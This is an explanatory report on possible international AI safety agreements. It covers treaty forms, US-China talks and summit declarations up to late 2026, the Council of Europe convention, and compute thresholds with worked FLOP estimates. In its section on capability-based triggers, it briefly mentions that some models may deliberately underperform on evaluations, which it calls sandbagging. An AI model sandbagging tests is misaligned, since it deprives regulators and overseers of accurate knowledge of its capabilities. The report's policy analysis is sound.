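# What international AI safety protocols could contain: transparency, testing and restrictions on dual-use systems

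## What is an international AI safety protocol?

An international AI safety protocol is an agreement between two or more states on how companies and governments develop, test, release or trade the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It might require each state to test new models before release, warn the others of a serious accident, or restrict who can buy certain computer chips.

People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time frontier models. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Frontier models are also dual-use: the abilities that make them valuable to civilians can serve weapons, cyberattacks or other serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that a system able to write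 working code can also help write malware. Some proposals look further ahead, to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, which is a different sense.)

### Why states might want an agreement

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found three reasons for going beyond national law. First, harm can cross borders, as when someone in one country uses a model from another to attack computers in a third. Second, the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so a government needs help from others to know who is building what. Third, competition between states gives each of them a motive to neglect safety.

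The last reason matters most to the argument. If a careless developer anywhere could give terrorists the means to build a weapon of mass destruction, a state that holds back its own developers falls behind while its citizens stay exposed to models built elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds the fear of falling behind in both leading countries. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China, and the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. In September 2026 President Donald Trump played down the need for checks on AI because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

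A mutual rule helps a state that would hold back if its rival did the same, but it offers much less to a state that wants to win. Trump spoke of keeping the American lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes that lead to be about seven months over China.

Some analysts favour cooperation without a bargain. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese specialists share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side's precautions depending on the other's. That should work for precautions that a state would take anyway for its own protection. It is hard to see how it would lead a state to take precautions that put it at a disadvantage to its rival, which are the ones for which other authors want an agreement.

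### The legal forms

An agreement between states can take several legal forms, and its title does not determine which. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is a treaty if it is in writing, international law governs it, the parties intend it to create legal rights and duties, and they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties.

The weakest form is the political declaration, in which governments announce a shared aim without binding themselves. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. Some documents titled "declaration" are binding, however. For example, the 1984 Joint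 Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

A memorandum of understanding is usually more practical and sets out working arrangements. Officials can conclude one without ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. Two AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models) could use a memorandum to share test results. Whether it binds them depends on what they intended.

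A treaty is equally binding in law whether it is bilateral, with two parties, or multilateral, with more, but two governments can usually agree sooner than fifty. Scholefield and colleagues found that some proposals start with a small group of countries for this reason. PauseAI, a campaign group, would bring in the United States and China first and then the European Union. After signing, a treaty often needs to be ratified before it takes effect. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024, but according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), it was still not binding in March 2026 because too few signatories had ratified it.

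A framework convention is a multilateral treaty in which the parties first agree on broad aims and a procedure, then negotiate protocols with specific duties. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which was followed two years later by the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Maas and Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommend this form for AI because duties can be precise where governments agree and the science is firm, and looser elsewhere. Because such a convention could stay too vague to matter, they would list the protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating each. Until those protocols exist, a framework convention may require less of its parties than a short bilateral treaty would.

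In treaty law, a "protocol" is nearly always an agreement attached to another treaty, as the Montreal Protocol is. Politicians use the word more loosely. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks in Beijing on AI guardrails, and Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two countries would set up a "protocol" for best practices, which need not be a treaty. In this report, "AI safety protocol" means any agreement between states on frontier AI, whatever its title and whether or not it is binding.

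Even a binding agreement may not last, because many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a departing state must also name the extraordinary events behind its decision. If a treaty has no exit clause, the general law of treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Withdrawals can still be disputed. Finke notes that the United Nations does not accept North Korea's departure from the NPT as legitimate.

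Some researchers doubt that governments can negotiate and ratify any AI treaty in the near future, because the main powers are rivals and take different approaches to regulation. They would rather build on "soft law", meaning voluntary codes, recommendations and technical standards, and add binding rules later if possible.

### How a frontier model comes into being, and where rules could act

Developing a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

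During training, the model processes huge numbers of examples, and the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called model weights, when the model makes mistakes. The weights make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it and alter it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like this measure because they can write it into a rule as a compute threshold, which is the amount of training compute above which the rule applies.

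The table lists the stages of a model's development and use, from the chips to its users. In practice, the stages overlap, and developers often repeat some of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where a rule could act |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A developer buys or rents computing capacity | Export licences; registers of large chip stocks |
| Data | Staff collect, clean and filter text, images and other material | Removal of dangerous technical knowledge |
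| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns, at great cost in compute | Advance notice of large training runs; a compute cap |
| Post-training | Developers refine the model with further examples and feedback | Tests at set intervals; protection of the weights against theft |
| Testing | Developers or outsiders measure what the model can do | Required tests, and a standard for passing them |
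| Internal use | The company's own staff put the model to work | Disclosure to a government; limits on risky uses |
| Release | Customers get access through the company's servers, or anyone can download the weights | Permission to release; conditions on open weights |
| After release | The developer watches for misuse and updates the system | Incident reports; a duty to restrict or withdraw access |

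A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. Pre-deployment testing covers both capabilities and safeguards, and happens before anyone releases the model or uses it widely.

A rule's place in this sequence matters a good deal. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still block a user or withdraw the model after something goes wrong. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies, so a rule has to apply before release to be effective. A rule that applies only from release also misses models that a company uses only internally, about which outsiders know little.

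Rules at the chip and training stages apply earlier, but they also have gaps. Developers can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to make another model highly capable. A limit on large training runs would not cover most distillation.

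### What arms control agreements are made of

Two older agreements come up constantly in writing about AI. Each combines a rule, a declaration, a check and a consequence.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency verifies these declarations by methods that do not rely on the state's word. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors track declared material through each facility, visit sites, monitor remotely, take environmental samples and study satellite images. A state that breaks the treaty risks sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council.

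The IAEA had such inspection agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, though what inspectors can establish varies widely. For 92 states, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that the *declared* material had stayed in peaceful use. It had not finished checking for undeclared material in 61 of them. The other 31 had not brought into force an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

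The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon. Each party must declare any chemical weapons it has held since 1946. The treaty's section on declarations, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons publishes as *A. Declarations*, covers details as specific as the quantity of each chemical and the coordinates of each store. Civilian industry must also report. *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, explains that states must declare certain chemicals above set amounts. A compute threshold would similarly cover only large training runs.

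Inspectors visit the declared sites routinely. Any party may also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory, and a state that violates the convention faces measures including sanctions, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.

Arms control is one model for an AI safety protocol. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also draws on treaties about civil aviation, shipping, tobacco and nuclear power plant safety, where governments share an interest in preventing accidents and have less reason to cheat.

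### Where AI differs

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The difference these works raise most often is that every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a model can be copied onto ordinary storage devices for almost nothing. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that experts from rival countries can confirm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method for AI that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens.

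Many authors therefore focus on chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers, and treat them as the counterpart of uranium. The comparison is limited because chips emit no detectable radiation, and because once a model's weights have been leaked or published, it is too late to control the chips used to train it.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Companies lobby, and they have trade secrets to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that in the 1990s American drug companies fought a proposed protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because they were concerned about such secrets. The convention still has no verification system. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that chemical weapons were unreliable and often of little military use, so states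 lost little by giving them up. AI could bring both military and commercial gains, and a military agreement would not end the commercial competition.

Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the atomic bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima. Even so, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could raise the same objection to a protocol that locked in countries' current positions in AI.

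A protocol also has to keep up with rapid progress in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it grew roughly sixfold in the eighteen months that the Council of Europe's convention waited for ratifications. Negotiators can allow for this by keeping technical details out of the main text. The NPT left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete draft treaty for AI, follows that example.

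## What have governments already agreed about AI safety?

Nearly all the international agreements on AI safety that governments had reached by December 2026 are non-binding political declarations. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention, a human rights treaty that does not cover national defence. The presidents of the United States and China have made announcements about AI after four meetings since November 2024, but none of these announcements limits what a company may train or release.

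### The United States and China, 2024 to September 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, two months before Biden left office. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Biden and Xi did not define "control" or provide a way to check it. A country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

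Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). He called them "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed 'Standard' AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no such standard exists and that the United States itself has only a patchwork of state laws.

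Reports conflict on what Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported an agreement to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. TNW, a technology news site, noted that the expected signed text had not appeared. Both reports could be right if the presidents agreed only to work on guardrails later, which would also fit Bessent's talk of a future "protocol" on best practices.

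US and Chinese officials discussed trade and AI again in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese side described the talks as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent was also pleased. The presidents sounded further apart. On the day they met, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

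The summit had two results on AI: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

The United States and China each published their own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the relevant passages, which are nearly the same. The American text says the next exchange is expected "by" November 2026, while the Chinese text says "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout.

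These texts commit the two governments to talk and to set up the channel. Berkowitz noted that they had not made clear which incidents would justify using it. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum concerns military crises in general. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw all this working-level contact as an effort to make relations more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders could. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that two days after the texts appeared, the Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

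### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

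Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting during a new dispute over advanced chips. The US government had announced tighter limits on China's access to them three days earlier.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI. In a television interview the next day, he said one of the trip's main achievements was that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the agreement in two different ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither country should launch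 a major military operation without human involvement.

Under the first rule, a drone could not select a target unless a person took part in the decision. Under the second, a commander would have to approve the operation, but software could then select targets within it. Bessent did not explain which operations are "major" or what a person must do to count as involved. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

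The understanding would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from only one side. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the account of Xinhua, China's state news agency. In that account, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account does not mention military decisions. Xi may have meant human control to include them, so Bessent could well be right, but other governments have no published Chinese promise to cite.

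Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" in an interview with the American broadcaster NBC, but said he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The wording may be inexact, because BigGo Finance and the White House press pool quote another of his remarks from that day differently. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. At most, then, the two presidents agreed that some guardrails would be good.

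It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview mentions the session, or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies. The topics AsiaOne lists for the meeting are tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which Ng reports will expire on 10 January 2027. AI is not among them, though it could come up.

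### Declarations at the AI summits

Larger groups of governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, which included the United States and China, accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to study the risks together. They held developers chiefly responsible for testing their models and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not require governments or companies to do any of this.

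At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards common thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. One example was a model that gave real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit, but it ended without common thresholds.

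Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, set limits on acceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The last promise is the closest any of the summits has come to restricting frontier models. But it is voluntary, each company sets its own limits, and no international body checks whether companies stay within them.

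At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments gave more attention to access, economic opportunity and the environment. About 60 signed the final statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. US Vice President JD Vance objected instead that excessive regulation could kill a new industry.

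The United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration probably attracted some of that support because it requires so little. Its initiatives, including one to pool tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, are voluntary.

Military AI has its own series of summits. At the one in A Coruña, Spain, also in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present backed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI. It also encouraged risk assessment, testing and, where security allowed, sharing information about national oversight. Neither the United States nor China backed it. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, their presidents accepted a related principle nine months later, in private and without a written text.

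### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights and democracy. Its convention on AI is the only instrument discussed here that legally binds states, and it binds only those that ratify it. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and had not met that requirement as of March 2026.

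A state that ratifies the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. It must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". It must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to get information about the system and to complain.

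For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter at least as much as its duties. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, which would exclude much of a company's work before release. States can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in some other way.

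Each party must report to the others on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Each must also have a domestic body to oversee compliance, but there are no international inspectors.

The European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed the convention, and the United States signed it under Biden. China, Russia and India have not signed it and did not take part in the negotiations. Because of these gaps in coverage and membership, the convention cannot do much about a race between American and Chinese developers, which it was not designed to address.

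### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They are to publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, and the resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

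Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, so it reaches countries that other forums leave out. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General reviewed seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN in 2024 and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. But neither the dialogue nor the panel can require a developer to disclose or test anything, and the panel's influence will depend on whether governments trust its findings.

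The US government came to oppose the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN.

### What governments want from global rules

Trump set out the American position at the APEC summit, telling the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, he then opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". A Spanish report, Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026), describes him as rejecting "globalist" regulation instead. The difference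 matters because "robust regulation" would include strict national laws, whereas "globalist regulation" suggests only international ones. Under either version, a protocol with binding limits would be unacceptable to Trump.

Trump's officials had been making the same case for some time. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI's benefits. Bessent has defended narrower cooperation with China as separate from the competition between the two countries. In the interview after Shenzhen, he also argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This position leaves room for an alert channel or an exchange of testing methods, since neither would slow American companies.

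EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July 2026, and that he asked in both Washington and Shenzhen that AI remain under human control. A year before the Shanghai speech, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host there.

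China's government still wants the use of AI to grow. IANS reported that at the APEC summit Xi called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth", urged other economies to use AI more, and announced $20 million for APEC cooperation. China also objects to American export controls on chips, which it considers unfair to its companies. Xi has asked for common rules, but in these reported remarks he names no limit that Chinese developers would have to accept. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen does not describe any specific safety mechanism either. Xi's support for coordination would be easier to judge if the Chinese government proposed a text that set out duties.

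Other governments do not align fully with either of the two. The European Union has its own binding law, the AI Act, and also signed the Council of Europe convention. Britain hosted the first summit but refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it found the text too weak on security. India pressed for wider access to AI when it hosted. Many poorer countries want a say in rules that would otherwise be written without them, which is a large part of the UN forum's appeal.

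### Which measures the agreements contain

In the table, "none" means the agreement has no specific measure of that kind. The entries for the US–China meetings are based partly on officials' descriptions because the governments have not published a joint text.

| Agreement | Binding? | Disclosure | Alerts | Testing | Restrictions | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | No | None | None | None | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |
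| Beijing summit, May 2026 | No published text | None | None | Best practices under discussion | Guardrails discussed, none published | None |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | No | Exchange of views on risks | Channel for AI incidents | None | None | None |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | No published text | None | None | Exchange of methods expected, not confirmed | Human involvement in major military action, on the US account | None |
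| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Encourages openness by developers | None | Developers responsible for testing | None | None |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | No | Companies publish safety frameworks | None | Companies assess their models' risks | Companies hold back models that exceed their own risk limits | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | None | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | None | None | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks | None | None |
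| A Coruña declaration on military AI, 2026 | No | Information on national oversight, where security allows | None | Encouraged | Human responsibility for weapons that use AI | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Information for people whose rights a system affects | None | Before first use, where appropriate | States must consider bans on some uses | Reports to other parties; domestic oversight |
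| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | None | None | None | None | None |

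## Which AI systems would the rules cover?

The political declarations that governments have signed refer to frontier AI without specifying which models count. A protocol that imposes duties has to specify them, because developers need to know whether the rules cover a planned model before they pay for it, and other governments need to be able to check. The protocol therefore needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model, its developer or its use that makes a rule apply.

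### Five possible triggers

Most proposals decide which systems to cover by training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the amount used later, without seeing the model. But training compute doesn't measure how a model behaves. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a model with safety training and one without it can have the same training compute.

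A model's measured capabilities are a more direct sign of its danger, but developers, AI safety institutes or outside testers can measure them only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler list several ways the results can mislead. Small changes in a question's wording can change the score, and testers cannot easily prove that an ability is absent. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and some models may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

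The number of users indicates how far a fault could spread. The company running the model can count them, though usually only after release. The EU's AI Act includes the number of users among its criteria for classifying models, and presumes a large market impact at 10,000 registered business users. A user count misses stolen models and models that a company keeps for its own staff. The AI Act may still cover in-house models, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

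Rules could depend on a developer's size, which a government can check from its accounts before training begins. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. This spares small firms those duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A well-funded start-up may earn almost nothing, and a military laboratory has no sales.

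Defining coverage by type of use works best when the danger comes from where a system is used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU law treats a system as high-risk if, for example, it serves as a safety component of a product. The business that deploys the system knows its purpose and can declare it. But a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to list in advance, and someone planning an attack will not declare their purpose.

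Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures by their own judgement. They gave training compute only a "medium" for its link to risk, but a "high" for how easy it is to measure, how hard it is to evade and how easily outsiders can check it. Capability evaluations scored higher on the link to risk but lower on the other three criteria. Rivals who distrust each other will care a good deal about outside checking, which helps explain why compute dominates the treaty drafts.

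### How to estimate training compute

A common rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

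A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore uses:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was about this size.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe this kind of estimate, which is based on the model's architecture, and another based on hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so the example would need about 33,000 chips running for a week. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so an inspector who assumed full speed would overestimate the total.

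In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the model. The formula should count only the parameters used for each token, because that count reflects the operations the chips perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count and about 6 × 10^25 with the larger. Hooker complained in 2024 that existing rules did not explain how to treat such models.

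Outsiders often lack the figures they need to estimate a model's training compute. Developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI has instead looked for models that score as well on public tests as models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This can identify models that may also exceed that level, but a treaty would need the developer's own figures and some way to check them.

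### The thresholds side by side

The lowest threshold comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil. Several of the others were collected in a review by Scholefield and colleagues. The last column applies each threshold to the 70-billion-parameter example.

| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Status in 2026 | Does 6.3 × 10^24 cross it? |
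|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 for regulation; 10^24 for a ban | Proposal | Yes, both |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 for monitoring; 10^24 for a ban | Proposal | Yes, both |
| Bilge's treaty draft | 10^23 for a joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for a ban | Proposal | Only the first |
| Trager and others | 10^24 | Proposal | Yes |
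| PauseAI | 10^25 | Proposal | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for presumed "systemic risk" | In force | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | No |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | In force | No |

Two of the drafts would ban the example model, but it falls outside the strictest tier of the EU's law. If it were trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would also pass the 10^25 threshold.

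The EU figure matters most in practice. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that these rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) relates this figure to a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data. For a model of that size, the 6ND formula gives about 17 trillion tokens.

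The sources discussed here report no compute threshold in China, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has advocated one. Their draft AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, makes training compute one of the criteria for "critical AI". Training compute would at least be a familiar measure to both American and Chinese negotiators.

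The figures in the table differ by a factor of 100,000. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million on rented chips. At the same rate, 10^24 costs $700,000 and 10^21 costs $700. Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold would therefore cover many university projects, and they suggest in their draft that systems above it be subject to outside audits and information security requirements.

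No one has derived any of these numbers from a measured level of danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and argues for a low figure on the grounds that setting it too high could be catastrophic. Hooker objects that the American and European governments never justified their thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25.

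### Does training compute track risk?

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), that lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each step is only a tendency, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still think this proxy is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model.

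Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that the tendency is stable enough to base a rule on. She shows that small models regularly beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

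These comparisons are weaker than they seem because they use parameter counts, while the laws' thresholds are in operations. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The 6ND formula gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times the compute despite being more than 20 times larger. Llama was still the better model with less compute, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered only Falcon.

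Her other main objection is that researchers can forecast a model's loss fairly well from its compute, but are poor at forecasting when a particular ability will appear. If governments cannot tell at what scale a model becomes able to help with a bioweapon, they have no scientific basis for setting the compute threshold at one power of ten rather than the next.

The American order set a special threshold for biology, which covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, using more than 10^23 operations. According to Hooker, one model had already used about six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping less than half of the training data biological. Heim and Koessler are also unsure about thresholds in biology, because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute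 of general-purpose models and the link between compute and ability is less well established for these tools.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues more narrowly that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though small models sometimes beat larger ones. A dangerous ability is therefore likely to appear first in a very large model. Most of this criticism doesn't refute that claim. Hooker, for example, compared Llama 3 8B with Falcon when both were behind the frontier. A compute threshold should work fairly well for the first model with a new ability, but badly for models that later match it with less compute.

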